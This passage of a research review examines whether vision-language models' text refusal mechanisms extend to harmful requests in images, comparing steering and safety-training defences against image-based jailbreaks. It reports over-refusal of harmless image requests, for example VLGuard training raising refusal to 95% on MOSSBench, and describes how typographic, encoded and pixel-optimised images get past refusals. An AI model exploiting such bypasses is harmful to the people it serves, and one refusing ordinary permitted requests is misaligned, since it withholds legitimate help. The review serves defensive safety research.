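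None of these three studies directly tests text refusal features on requests delivered as images. The components for such a test already exist, because Joad et al. and Kravets et al. both worked with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers could give a VLM built on either model the same harmful requests as text, as images of lettering and as images of scenes, along with matched harmless versions, and record the shared refusal features at the last token before the answer. They would first need to check that the dictionary still reconstructs the hidden state at that token when an image is present. Switching the features off would then show whether the model depends on them to refuse requests in images.

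## Can refusal on images be restored without training?

Adding a refusal vector to every input makes a model refuse harmful images but also ruins its answers to ordinary questions. Guo and colleagues saw this when they added the text refusal direction at every layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests delivered as images fell from 82.1% to 3.5%. But accuracy on MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions about images with up to ten answer options, fell from 25.0% to 9.2%, about the level of guessing. Guo and colleagues attribute this loss to false refusals.

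Re-routing means letting image inputs reach a refusal mechanism the model already has. A correction is evidence of re-routing if the model then refuses more requests whose harm is in the image and still answers harmless requests that come with images. The evidence is stronger if the correction doesn't itself push hidden states towards refusal, because the extra refusals must then come from the model's own processing. A correction that only undoes the image's effect should bring refusal up to the rate for the same requests in text. If the model refuses more often than that, the correction has probably added a general push towards refusal.

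### Converting the image to text

The simplest way to trigger the refusal mechanism for text is to turn the image into text. Gou and colleagues proposed one such method, ECSO, in 2024. The model answers the request, then judges whether its answer is safe. If it judges the answer unsafe, it describes the image in words and answers again from the description. A refusal in this second answer is therefore a response to text. It confirms that the text mechanism still works, but not that an image can trigger it.

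D'Incà and colleagues tested ECSO on five recent VLMs, using harmful images from HADES and a neutral instruction to list how to perform the activity in the image. Molmo2's refusal rate rose from 17.2% to 73.2%, but the other four models' rates rose by about five points at most. The self-check, which leaves out the image, seems to be the weak step. Gemma 3's refusal rate stayed at 17.9%, although Llama Guard rated more than 60% of its original answers unsafe. Llama Guard had an advantage, because D'Incà and colleagues also gave it the harmful written request that HADES pairs with each image. Even so, ECSO can't correct a harmful answer that the model classifies as safe.

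### Undoing the effect of an attached image

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, corrected the hidden state instead of replacing the image. Their method, CMRM, estimates what attaching an image does to a written request. It runs the request once on its own, giving the hidden state h_t, and once with a meaningless image, giving h_c. It then adds the difference to the hidden state h for the real image:

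h′ = h + α(h_t − h_c)

The correction applies to the last token at every layer, and α sets its strength. One version computes the difference separately for each request. Another needs less computation because it uses a single vector per layer, the main direction along which the differences vary across a set of examples.

The researchers tested CMRM on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful written requests paired with harmless photographs. Without the correction, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 61.53% of them. The shared vector reduced this to 5.41%, and the per-request version reduced it to 3.15%. The rate was 1.91% when the same requests came without images. Scores on two tests of ordinary ability fell by about two points at most, so the model had not started refusing everything.

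This is good evidence that an image can interfere with a refusal mechanism that otherwise works, but only weak evidence about requests delivered as images, because the harm was always in the text. If the attached image is itself blank, h equals h_c, and with α = 1 the formula gives h_t, a hidden state that already leads to refusal. But in a typographic request, the text on its own is only a neutral instruction, so there is no refusal in h_t to restore.

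CMRM also seems to do more than undo the effect of the image. On a set of jailbreak prompts, LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate was 12.73% with text alone, but 4.55% with a photograph and the per-request correction, possibly because each layer passes its hidden state to the next, so adding the correction at all 32 layers may overshoot. Applying the shared vector only at layers 5 to 24 left the unsafe rate on VLSafe at 16.94%, which suggests that much of the effect depends on correcting nearly every layer.

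*VLM-GUARD* (2025) amplifies refusal more explicitly. It finds the directions that best capture how hidden states differ between 64 harmful and 64 harmless written questions. If an input's hidden state already lies on the harmful side, the method strengthens the state's component along those directions. On 100 requests that combine an image with text, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's ASR from 72% to 6%.

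However, wrapping the request in a written reminder to behave responsibly lowered the ASR to 10%, a difference of only four requests. *VLM-GUARD* also reduced the ASR on plain written requests from 15% to 4%, so it strengthened refusal in general rather than just letting images trigger it. The researchers measured answer quality by perplexity, which reflects how predictable the text is to another language model. A fluent refusal of a harmless question would score well, so perplexity can't detect over-refusal.

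### Removing drift without adding refusal

Guo and colleagues' method, ReGap, comes closest to passing the test for re-routing because the vector it subtracts doesn't point towards or away from refusal. That vector is g, the part of the average drift perpendicular to the refusal direction r. The basic correction is:

h′ = h − λg

Because g is perpendicular to r, h′ · r equals h · r, so the correction doesn't change the projection onto the refusal direction at the layer where it applies. If the projection rises in later layers, those layers must have responded to the correction.

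To measure this response, Guo and colleagues applied a small correction in the earlier layers and compared the resulting hidden state, h̃, with the original one, h₀, at a later layer:

S = (h̃ − h₀) · r / ‖r‖

A positive S means the correction moved the input towards refusal. In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, S grew through the middle and late layers for harmful inputs. It was higher for harmful inputs that the model had originally answered than for those it had refused. S changed only slightly for harmless inputs.

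Harmful inputs moved further towards refusal than harmless ones, which is good evidence for re-routing even if the subtraction also pushed inputs directly along the refusal direction. Such a push is possible because the refusal direction differs between layers, so a vector that is perpendicular to it at layer 10 may not be perpendicular at layer 11. But the researchers subtracted the same vector at the same strength from every input, so the push would be the same for every input and can't explain the difference between harmful and harmless ones. That difference must come from how the later layers processed each input.

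A fixed correction reduced unsafe answers across models. Mild corrections sometimes improved ordinary performance, but strong ones damaged it, presumably because g also contains useful information about the image. ReGap therefore sets the strength separately for each input. It first applies a small correction (λ = 0.1) and measures S at one layer. If S is above a threshold, it applies a stronger correction; otherwise, it applies a weaker one or none. ReGap makes these corrections only while the model processes the input, not while it generates the answer.

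All nine published thresholds are negative, which complicates the idea that the gate detects recovering refusal. At least 97% of harmless inputs fell below them, so the small correction must have moved nearly all of these inputs away from refusal at the chosen layers. A harmful input can pass the gate even if it also moves away from refusal, as long as it moves by less than the threshold's magnitude. Harmful and harmless inputs do respond differently to the correction, but some of that difference may come from the kind of request, since the harmful inputs come from safety benchmarks and the harmless ones from a general instruction set.

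The table compares ReGap with two other corrections. One adds the refusal vector to every input. The other, Zou and colleagues' ShiftDC, corrects only the part of the shift along the refusal direction. The first row for each model gives the ASR on requests delivered as images in Omni-SafetyBench.

| Model | Measure | No correction | Refusal vector | ShiftDC | ReGap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | ASR, image requests | 82.1% | 3.5% | 53.0% | 17.1% |
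| | ASR, *MM-SafetyBench* | 76.8% | 1.8% | 46.3% | 14.2% |
| | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | 25.0% | 9.2% | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | ASR, image requests | 86.4% | 6.5% | 70.7% | 30.6% |
| | ASR, *MM-SafetyBench* | 69.8% | 23.6% | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | 43.4% | 16.2% | 42.5% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | ASR, image requests | 83.8% | 49.8% | 54.1% | 48.5% |
| | ASR, *MM-SafetyBench* | 58.1% | 21.0% | 26.9% | 36.3% |
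| | Accuracy, MMMU-Pro | 50.0% | 25.6% | 40.4% | 50.6% |

In Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, ReGap cut the ASR on both sets of images by more than 60 points without lowering accuracy. In Qwen3-Omni, about half of the image requests that the model understood still succeeded with ReGap. Adding the refusal vector worked no better, so drift may not be the only thing that stops this model from refusing.

MiniCPM-o-4.5 improved a lot on Omni-SafetyBench but hardly at all on MM-SafetyBench, where its ASR fell from 69.8% to 65.4%. The gate probably isn't the cause, because in a separate check it identified every harmful input with an image and text for this model. That check probably used MM-SafetyBench, since the number of inputs reported for the other two models matches the MM-SafetyBench sample of 644 requests in three image formats. More likely, the correction transferred poorly. Guo and colleagues had estimated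 the drift from other requests in Omni-SafetyBench, and the resulting vector may suit that benchmark's images better. However, the same procedure transferred well in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B.

The two ASRs also measure different things. On Omni-SafetyBench, the ASR covers only requests that the model understood. On *MM-SafetyBench*, it is 100% minus the refusal rate, so it counts confused answers as successful attacks. It also counts ordinary answers to questions about legal or financial advice, which a model might answer even if they were asked in text. An ASR of 65.4% therefore doesn't mean that 65.4% of the answers were harmful.

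ShiftDC did better than ReGap on *MM-SafetyBench* for two of the three models. The two methods correct perpendicular parts of the same shift, so both parts seem to contribute to the failures. But some of ShiftDC's benefit may come from the captions it uses.

The biggest gap in ReGap's evaluation is that Guo and colleagues report no refusal rate for harmless inputs of any kind. MMMU-Pro counts a refusal as a wrong answer, so stable accuracy rules out widespread refusal of ordinary questions, but the model could still be refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

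### Amplifying refusal only for harmful images

D'Incà and colleagues' method, MARS, does push hidden states towards refusal, but only for images that already appear harmful after centring. It computes the projection p of the centred hidden state onto the unit refusal direction u. If p is zero or negative, it leaves the input alone. If p is positive, it applies:

h′ = h + αpu, where α = R / p

R is the distance from the centred hidden state to the nearer of two averages, one for text prompts the model accepted and one for those it refused. D'Incà and colleagues chose this limit to keep the hidden state within a region the text prompts cover.

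Because α contains 1/p, the two p's cancel and the push is Ru. (The real formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) An image barely on the refusal side therefore gets the same full push as one that projects strongly onto the refusal direction. In effect, MARS is a detector connected to a refusal vector. Its successes show that the centred text direction can pick out harmful images, and that a push along this direction still causes refusal when an image is present. They don't show that the model would connect detection to refusal by itself.

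R also includes distance in directions unrelated to refusal, so the push can move the hidden state too far along u. If the nearer average is 3 units away along u and 4 units away in a perpendicular direction, R is 5, and the push moves the hidden state 2 units too far.

MARS steers at a single layer, chosen without harmful images. The selection favors layers where the refusal direction computed from one set of prompts matches the direction from another set, where harmful and harmless text prompts are easy to tell apart, and where harmless prompts fall well on the accepted side. When D'Incà and colleagues steered every layer instead, Gemma 3 refused only 0.8% of harmful images, and InternVL 3.5's accuracy on MMMU-Pro fell by half.

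The table shows refusal rates when the models captioned images from ViSU, along with accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

| Model | Harmful images refused, before | After | Harmless images refused, before | After | Accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 26.5% | 26.6% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 0.1% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 34.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 10.3% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
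| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 0.1% | 2.2% | 39.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 35.6% | 24.5% |

In every model, refusal rose far more for harmful images than for harmless ones. Much of this selectivity comes from centring. Without it, Molmo2 refused nearly all harmless images. Centring had a smaller effect on Qwen3-VL, which refused 14.8% of harmless images without it and 2.2% with it. AdaSteer, an earlier steering method designed for text-only models, raised Qwen3-VL's refusal of harmful images to only 18.6%.

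A low refusal rate on harmless captions doesn't guarantee that a model stays accurate on other tasks. Qwen3.5 refused just 0.6% of harmless images, but its accuracy fell by 11 points on MMMU-Pro and from 50.8% to 38.2% on MMMU, an easier version of the test. D'Incà and colleagues describe this as modest over-refusal, but the accuracy scores alone don't show whether the model refused the questions or answered them wrongly.

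The captioning task is also a poor test of whether refusal improved, because asking for a caption is usually harmless. Many of the new refusals might count as over-refusal by the standard of *DUAL-Bench*. The ViSU results support the claim that the hidden states contain information about harm more strongly than the claim that MARS makes the right decisions.

The HADES experiment is closer to the question because the user asks how to perform the activity in the image. D'Incà and colleagues also measured how often the same models refused when the image came with HADES's original harmful request as text.

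| Model | Harmful written request | Neutral instruction | Neutral instruction with MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 85.7% | 17.9% | 59.2% |
| Molmo2 8B | 89.4% | 17.2% | 95.8% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 76.6% | 16.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 94.7% | 62.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 96.5% | 65.3% | 99.5% |

MARS recovered most of the lost refusals in Gemma 3 and raised refusal in the other four models above the rate for harmful text. This is consistent with MARS adding refusal rather than only removing an obstacle to it. D'Incà and colleagues report no matching test with harmless activities and the same instruction, so some of the increase could be a general reluctance to give instructions based on images.

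Keyword scoring also overstates how safe some of these refusals are. By this measure, InternVL 3.5 refused 88.3% of the requests, leaving 11.7% unrefused, but Llama Guard rated 20.2% of its responses unsafe. At least 8.5% of the responses therefore contained a stock refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. Some of these ratings may be wrong, but in other cases the model may have apologised and then complied.

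MARS can have some effect even in a model with weak text refusal. It raised LLaVA-1.5 13B's refusal rate on HADES by 32.1 points, using a direction computed from only 33 refused prompts. MARS's direction also carries over to video, though unevenly across models. When a harmless question accompanied a harmful video, Qwen3-VL's refusal rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%, but InternVL 3.5's rose only from 4.7% to 11.9%, even though MARS works well on images in that model.

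### Turning down the image or protecting harmless inputs

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models*, leave the hidden states of the text alone and turn down parts of the image. Their method, DTR, multiplies each visual token by a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the weights w by minimising:

L(w) = h(w) · v + λ‖h − h(w)‖

h is the original hidden state at the last token, h(w) is the same state after reweighting, and v is a unit vector pointing from harmful text towards harmless text. The first term rewards weights that move the input towards refusal. The second penalises large changes, so ordinary inputs stay much the same. DTR takes only a few optimisation steps and then drops visual tokens whose weights have become very small.

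DTR relies on harmful inputs being able to move further towards refusal than ordinary ones. In a test of this, the same optimisation moved 100 harmful inputs from HADES much further than 100 ordinary questions from MM-Vet. DTR can only weaken visual tokens and adds no refusal vector to the hidden state, so the model's own layers produce the movement. However, the optimiser searches for refusal, so this result is weaker evidence of re-routing than ReGap's, whose correction does not aim at refusal.

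The comparison also favours DTR because HADES normally pairs its images with harmful written requests. Reducing the image's influence leaves the model with a request that it may already refuse as text, whereas an ordinary question about fruit contains no harmful request. Typographic requests are a harder test, because removing the whole image would leave only a neutral instruction. DTR would have to keep the tokens that carry the request and weaken those that interfere with refusal.

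Jiang, Liang and colleagues tested DTR on five VLMs with all these kinds of input, and report that it beat existing defences, including ShiftDC, on both safety and ordinary tasks. They needed only 32 harmful and 32 harmless text prompts to estimate v, and larger sets helped little. Computing v from different collections of prompts changed the ASR by only 2 to 6 points. The text direction therefore seems fairly stable, even though the inputs it corrects contain images.

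Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models*, protect harmless inputs in the design of the steering itself. Instead of adding a fixed vector, their method, NullSteer, applies a linear transformation to the hidden state. In simplified form:

h′ = h + Mh, with Mb = 0 for every b in the harmless subspace

The harmless subspace is the set of directions along which harmless inputs vary. For example, suppose hidden states have three components and harmless inputs have nonzero values only in the first two. M would then convert only the third component into a push towards refusal. A harmless input would get no push, and a harmful input with a third component of 2 would get twice the push of one with a third component of 1.

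The guarantee depends on how accurately the subspace is estimated. An unfamiliar harmless image may have a component outside the subspace and receive a push. A harmful image that lies entirely inside it receives none, as would happen if the backbone formed no distinct representation of the harm. Where the method works, the representations of harmful inputs must therefore contain something that the harmless examples lack, which could reflect either the harm or the attack's format.

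Some of the tests use images with small pixel changes optimised to defeat refusal, which makes format a particular concern. Zhu and colleagues report that NullSteer lowered MiniGPT-4's attack success rate by more than 15% on average, with comparable performance on general benchmarks. It also remained effective against stronger pixel changes than those used to build it, with a jailbreak rate of 9.0%. When the attacker knew the steering vectors and their strengths, NullSteer still cut the jailbreak rate from 49.1% to 19.3% in one setting.

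Such images work by disrupting the model, much like the optimised strings that suppressed the refusal direction in Arditi and colleagues' text experiments. Blocking that disruption is useful, but it doesn't establish that a request written or shown in an image can reach the refusal mechanism. A more direct test would ask the model to follow the instructions in *DUAL-Bench*'s matched images, such as one for making a bomb and one for making a cake. If NullSteer or ReGap made the model refuse to help with the bomb but still help with the cake, the correction would have let the meaning of the request reach the refusal mechanism.

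## Does safety training reconnect the old mechanism or build a new one?

Developers can also make a VLM refuse harmful images by training it further. If the trained model then refuses to explain a picture of somebody making a bomb, the training may have reconnected images to the refusal mechanism that the model already used for text. Or it may have built a new mechanism, such as a detector for pictures of wires and powders that directly triggers a refusal. A reconnected mechanism should cover every kind of harm that the model refuses in text, while a new one may cover only harms that resemble its training examples.

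If a model was never trained on images paired with refusals, it had little opportunity to learn which images to refuse, so its new refusals probably depend on a mechanism it already had. Training on harmful images paired with refusals could either reconnect the old mechanism or build a new one.

### Training without examples of refusal

Xu and colleagues concluded that the hidden states of images lie too far from those of matching captions, so they designed a training method, TGA, that makes the backbone process an image more like text with the same meaning. Ordinary visual instruction tuning doesn't directly correct this gap, because it rewards the model only for producing the right answer.

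They trained a VLM with Mistral-7B as its backbone on LLaVA's data. An existing VLM wrote a caption for each image, and a search model found a related text in a collection of about 1.16 million. The backbone processed the caption by itself, then the related text, the image and the instruction together. Let Cⱼ, Rⱼ and Iⱼ be the average hidden states of the caption, the related text and the image at layer j. TGA adds this loss to the usual one for predicting the answer:

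loss = Σⱼ ( −cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ) + log[1 + exp(cos(Rⱼ, Cⱼ) − cos(Iⱼ, Cⱼ))] )

The first term pulls the image towards its caption. The second strengthens that pull, especially when the image is less similar to the caption than the related text is. For example, if similarity to the caption is 0.7 for the related text and 0.6 for the image, the loss at that layer is about 0.14. If the image's similarity rises to 0.8, the loss falls to about −0.16. The formula has no term for harm or refusal.

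The table shows how often each model avoided a toxic response when told to describe harmful content.

| Subject | Mistral-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral, images | TGA, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.46% | 1.95% | 30.83% |
| Knives | 45.91% | 1.22% | 29.42% |
| Insulting gestures | 43.18% | 0.78% | 22.73% |
| Alcohol | 32.52% | 0.25% | 17.92% |
| Pornography | 27.45% | 1.05% | 20.65% |
| Cigarettes | 22.57% | 0.17% | 17.29% |
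| Gore | 12.31% | 0.56% | 9.48% |

TGA recovered between 53% and 77% of the backbone's defence rate on captions. It also did best on the subjects where the backbone did best, with a correlation of about 0.95 across the seven subjects. We would expect this if images now reached the backbone's own mechanism, because TGA would then share its strengths and weaknesses. But some subjects may be easier to describe without toxicity, which would produce the same pattern.

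The claim that TGA uses no safety data also needs qualifying. The text collection included 5,000 toxic texts, and the model can receive a retrieved text during testing as well as training. Some of its refusals could therefore be reactions to harmful words in the retrieved text. This can't be the whole explanation, because TGA still did better than LLaVA-1.5 when it received no retrieved text.

TGA performed about as well as comparable VLMs on ordinary visual tasks. But the main safety test contains only harmful images, so it doesn't show whether the model responds to the picture or to the instruction to describe toxic content.

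### Unlearning harmful answers in text

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, trained two LLaVA models on harmful text and no images. Their method, unlearning, makes a model less likely to produce particular answers without retraining it from scratch. It combines three losses:

L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_same

L_harm is the usual loss for predicting a harmful answer, and the minus sign makes that answer less likely. L_refuse trains the model to give a stock refusal to the same question. L_same measures how far the trained model's predictions on harmless questions have moved from the original model's. The researchers changed only the language model, using LoRA adapters.

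The table shows attack success rates (ASR) for LLaVA-1.5-7B, with Llama Guard as the judge. Jailbreak in Pieces pairs harmless wording with specially altered images, and JailbreakV is a broad collection of attacks that include images.

| Training | Harmful text | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailbreakV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| Unlearning on *FigStep* images | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% |
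| Fine-tuning on JailbreakV | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% |

Text unlearning worked better than training on *FigStep*'s images, and on Jailbreak in Pieces it worked about as well as fine-tuning on JailbreakV. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the range of harms in the training data matters more than whether it includes images. Text unlearning also took only 2.2 hours, instead of about 14.

The result on Jailbreak in Pieces is good evidence that the training didn't build a new image detector, since it contained no images. In one published example, the user asks how to create the objects in an image. The trained model identifies a marijuana pipe and other drug-related items and declines to explain how to make them.

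However, the images may not be reaching the refusal mechanism either. The first loss penalises harmful answers directly, and Chakraborty and colleagues report that the trained model often starts a harmful answer and then turns away from harm. It could be reacting to the text it has just written rather than to the image. Counting the refusals that begin with the first token would help separate these two explanations.

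The model's accuracy on ordinary questions about images barely changed (68.2% to 68.5%), though these questions seldom resemble harmful requests.

Training on text doesn't always transfer this well. When Lee and colleagues trained a vision-language model on text-only preferences, its attack success rate on images fell by less than five points. They used a different training method and different tests, so it is unclear which difference explains the smaller drop.

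Xu and colleagues' comparison seems to favour TGA over text unlearning, since TGA had the higher defence rate on all seven subjects (30.8% against 21.4% for guns, for example). But the model they label textual unlearning has the name Chakraborty and colleagues used for unlearning on *FigStep* images, so the comparison may not involve text unlearning.

### Why transfer between text and images is uneven

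Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, applied the same kind of unlearning in both directions. They trained three VLMs on 1,500 harmful text examples and tested them on *FigStep*'s typographic requests. Separately, they trained the same VLMs on 1,500 attacks with images and tested them on 72 written prompts (12 topics in six styles). The table gives ASR before and after training, as judged by Llama Guard.

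| Model | Typographic requests, before | After text unlearning | Written prompts, before | After image unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 33.8% | 0.4% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 12.4% | 0.0% | 15.3% | 2.8% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 31.9% | 9.7% |

Unlearning in text nearly eliminated unsafe answers to typographic requests, though IDEFICS gave almost none to begin with. Unlearning with images left more unsafe answers to written prompts. A plausible reason is that the backbone has to turn lettering into language to follow a typographic request, which involves processing that text training has changed. Written requests don't need image-specific processing, so changes to it wouldn't affect them.

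The two directions also differ in their training data and test prompts. *FigStep* uses one visual format, while the written prompts range from direct questions to plots for novels. Some of these written prompts are arguably harmless, such as a question about the materials used for demolition in mining. LLaVA was about equally vulnerable to both sets before training, so a difference in difficulty is less likely to explain its results.

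Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how each combines text and images. LLaVA places visual tokens beside text tokens, which they argue lets the language model handle the two separately. InstructBLIP compresses each image into 32 vectors, and IDEFICS feeds image information into the language model through attention layers spread throughout it. They argue that safety training transfers better in these two models because they combine images and text more tightly.

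That is possible, but the evidence is weak. The models also differ in their vision encoders and training, and 13.9% of 72 prompts is only ten unsafe answers. A second experiment repeated the image unlearning with adapters in the language model and apparently the same data. IDEFICS's ASR fell to 1.4%, compared with 9.7% in the first experiment, and was lower than InstructBLIP's 2.8%. The ranking of the two tightly coupled models may therefore be largely noise.

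In the second experiment, training adapters only in the vision encoder or only in the connecting network never made the models' answers to written prompts safer. Balaji and colleagues take this as evidence that the language model is the part to train, but in LLaVA a request with no image never passes through the other two parts, so training them could not have affected the answer.

### How far text unlearning extends to new images

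The rate was much higher than 0.4% for other kinds of typographic request. Balaji and colleagues made 90 new images in 11 styles, including role-play, foreign languages and encoded text. After text unlearning, the three models answered 16.3% to 39.4% of them unsafely, and 57.7% to 69.2% of responses contained no refusal phrase. The researchers call the unlearning shallow, meaning it suppresses harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

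They don't report how the original models answered these images, so we can't tell how much of the earlier behaviour returned. They also didn't give the trained models the same requests as text. A request encoded in base64 might get past the refusal mechanism as text too, in which case the failure would have little to do with images.

For models after unlearning, the judge, Llama Guard, missed 74% of the answers that human annotators labeled unsafe, so the true rates of unsafe answers could be considerably higher. The result for LLaVA on *FigStep* is more certain, because only 0.9% of its responses lacked a refusal phrase.

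To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues trained only the parts of the language model with the greatest estimated influence on both text and images. After image unlearning, LLaVA's attack success rate on written prompts fell from 13.9% to 1.4%, but the share of answers without a refusal phrase rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%. In published examples, the model repeats the user's question or repeatedly says it doesn't understand. The model became less dangerous, but these results aren't evidence that a refusal mechanism started working.

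They also compared hidden states before and after training using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure where 1 means no change. In LLaVA, text unlearning left the representations of harmful images almost unchanged, with a CKA of 0.95. They infer that training mainly moved the boundary between answering and refusing, and did so near the model's output. If so, images may already have carried a weak refusal signal, and training lowered the threshold for refusing.

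However, CKA subtracts the average of each set before comparing them. If training had pushed every harmful image the same distance along the refusal direction, CKA would not have changed. Measuring the projection onto that direction before and after training would be more informative. A lower threshold should also make the model refuse more harmless images, which the study doesn't test.

### Training on refusals that involve images

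Training on harmful images is more direct, but it can make a model refuse most harmless requests too. Lee and colleagues' VLGuard-trained model refused most harmless XSTest questions, and newer models can be affected just as badly. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* cites a result in which VLGuard training raised Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's refusal rate from 21.0% to 95.0% on MOSSBench, a set of harmless image requests that look risky. The training may have taught the model a new rule to refuse whenever there is an image, or it may have pushed every image far along the old refusal direction.

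*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* describes a more selective method for fixing models' failure to refuse harmful requests to locate something in a picture. For example, a model might refuse to say where in a room someone could take drugs unnoticed, but draw a box around the spot when asked to locate it. The work tests whether training can extend an existing refusal to a form of request where it had failed. It doesn't test requests delivered as images, because the picture is usually harmless and the harm is in the written question.

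The researchers fine-tuned only the language model in Qwen3-VL-8B and VisionReasoner-7B. They used 120 to 300 refusals, 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests and 1,548 ordinary object-locating tasks. For the harmless requests, they used each model's own correct answers as training targets.

They measured refusals of requests for direct harm, questions that invite stereotypes, and requests to misuse robots. No training example involved robots. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B refused to mark a location after different kinds of refusal training. The last row gives the original model's refusal rate for the same requests posed as questions.

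| Refusals in the training data | Direct harm | Stereotypes | Robot misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.7% | 15.0% | 4.9% |
| 50 about stereotypes | 78.5% | 90.7% | 25.6% |
| 70 about direct harm | 93.5% | 73.4% | 82.9% |
| All 120 | 96.5% | 92.8% | 68.9% |
| Original model, posed as questions | 78.0% | 88.8% | 45.7% |

The second row is the best evidence for reconnection in this study. After training on only 50 refusals about stereotypes, the model refused to mark locations for 78.5% of direct-harm requests, almost exactly as often as the original model refused the same requests written as questions. A new mechanism that detects stereotypes should not respond to a request such as marking a hiding place for drug use. The model also refused only 4.0% of harmless location requests from the same source, so it hadn't just stopped marking locations.

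The third row fits reconnection less well. Training on direct harm raised refusal of robot misuse to 82.9%, far above the original model's 45.7% for questions. Reconnection alone would not raise refusal above the original rate, so the training must also have strengthened refusal or taught the model something new about harm.

After training on all 120 refusals and the harmless examples, the model refused fewer than 4% of harmless location requests on the two sets similar to its training data. On MOSSBench, its refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 15.3% to 24.7%. The 120 refusals alone taught the model to refuse too broadly, and it needed the harmless examples to learn when not to refuse. When the researchers left those examples out, the MOSSBench rate rose to 91.3%, and the model refused every harmless location request in the stereotype set.

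The form of the training requests also mattered. A version trained on 20 refusals of questions and none of location requests refused at most 3.0% of harmful location requests in any of the three tests. A version trained on 100 refusals of location requests and none of questions refused more harmful requests in both forms. The different numbers of training refusals weaken the comparison, but the 20 refusals did raise refusal of questions about direct harm from 78.0% to 86.5%.

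VisionReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, may already have recognised much of the harm. Before the training, its reasoning supported refusal on 64.5% of the harmful stereotype requests, yet it marked a person in over 99% of its answers. In those cases, training would only have needed to connect that recognition to the answer. But its reasoning supported refusal on only 12.5% of the direct harm requests.

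### Movement towards the old refusal direction

*Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* also measures where requests lie along a text refusal direction u. Let μ₀ be the average hidden state for harmless text prompts and μ₁ the average for harmful ones. The position of a hidden state h is then:

P = (h − μ₀) · u / ((μ₁ − μ₀) · u)

On this direction's scale, the average harmless prompt sits at 0 and the average harmful one at 1. After training, harmful location requests rose from 0.08 to 0.49 in VisionReasoner and from 0.23 to 0.56 in Qwen3-VL. Harmless ones rose much less, from 0.04 to 0.11 in VisionReasoner and from 0.15 to 0.25 in Qwen3-VL.

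This is consistent with safety training reconnecting the old mechanism, but any refusal mechanism, old or new, might produce it, because the hidden state at the last token before the answer also reflects what the model is about to write.

One version of the training partly avoids this problem. It taught Qwen3-VL to keep its usual output format, with a meaningless box and a refusal in the label, so refusals and ordinary answers begin in much the same way. Harmful requests still moved from 0.23 to 0.50, so the movement probably reflects more than the choice of first word. However, the model may already represent the refusal it will write later.

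It is also unclear whether the requests moved towards the original model's direction. The study describes the direction as each model's own and doesn't specify whether it measured the trained models against the original one. If it recomputed u after training, the direction itself could have changed as well as the harmful requests. Measuring every model against the original model's u would show whether the requests moved towards it.

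### Telling an old mechanism from a new one

The amount of training data needed is only weak evidence of whether safety training reconnects the old mechanism or builds a new one. Reconnection should need few examples because the old mechanism already distinguishes what to refuse, and training on 50 refusals was enough to restore most refusals of direct harm. But training on only 120 refusals, without harmless examples, was also enough to produce blunt refusal. A small dataset is stronger evidence of reconnection when the resulting refusals are selective and cover harms missing from the data.

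Transfer to unseen kinds of image is a better test, and researchers have done parts of it. TGA was trained on mostly harmless pictures and improved on harmful ones. Text unlearning transferred to *FigStep* but much less reliably to the new typographic images. A cleaner experiment, which none of these studies has run, would train a model to refuse typographic requests about weapons, then test it on depicted requests about drugs. It would include matched harmless pictures and compare the refusal rate with that for the same requests in text.

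The most direct test is to remove the old mechanism after safety training. Researchers would use text alone to find the refusal direction or the safety neurons in the original model, then ablate them in the safety-trained model. If the model still refused the harmful images it had learned to refuse, training must have built another route. Ablating random directions would be an essential control, since Li and colleagues found that even this can disturb image refusals. Xu and colleagues, Chakraborty and colleagues, Balaji and colleagues, and *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* don't report such a test.

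Even a clear result would not rule out that training built a new detector for harmful pictures in the early layers and connected it to the old refusal direction. Harmful images would then shift the model's activations along that direction, and ablating it would stop the refusals, even though the part that recognises harm was new.

Researchers could look for such a detector by switching off the LoRA adapters one layer at a time. If the trained model still refused harmful images with the early adapters off, the detector would not depend on changes in those layers. Balaji and colleagues found the largest changes in layers 24 to 31, which may mean that unlearning acts late, but the size of a change doesn't show what it does. Researchers could test this directly by switching off the adapters first in those layers and then only in the earlier ones.
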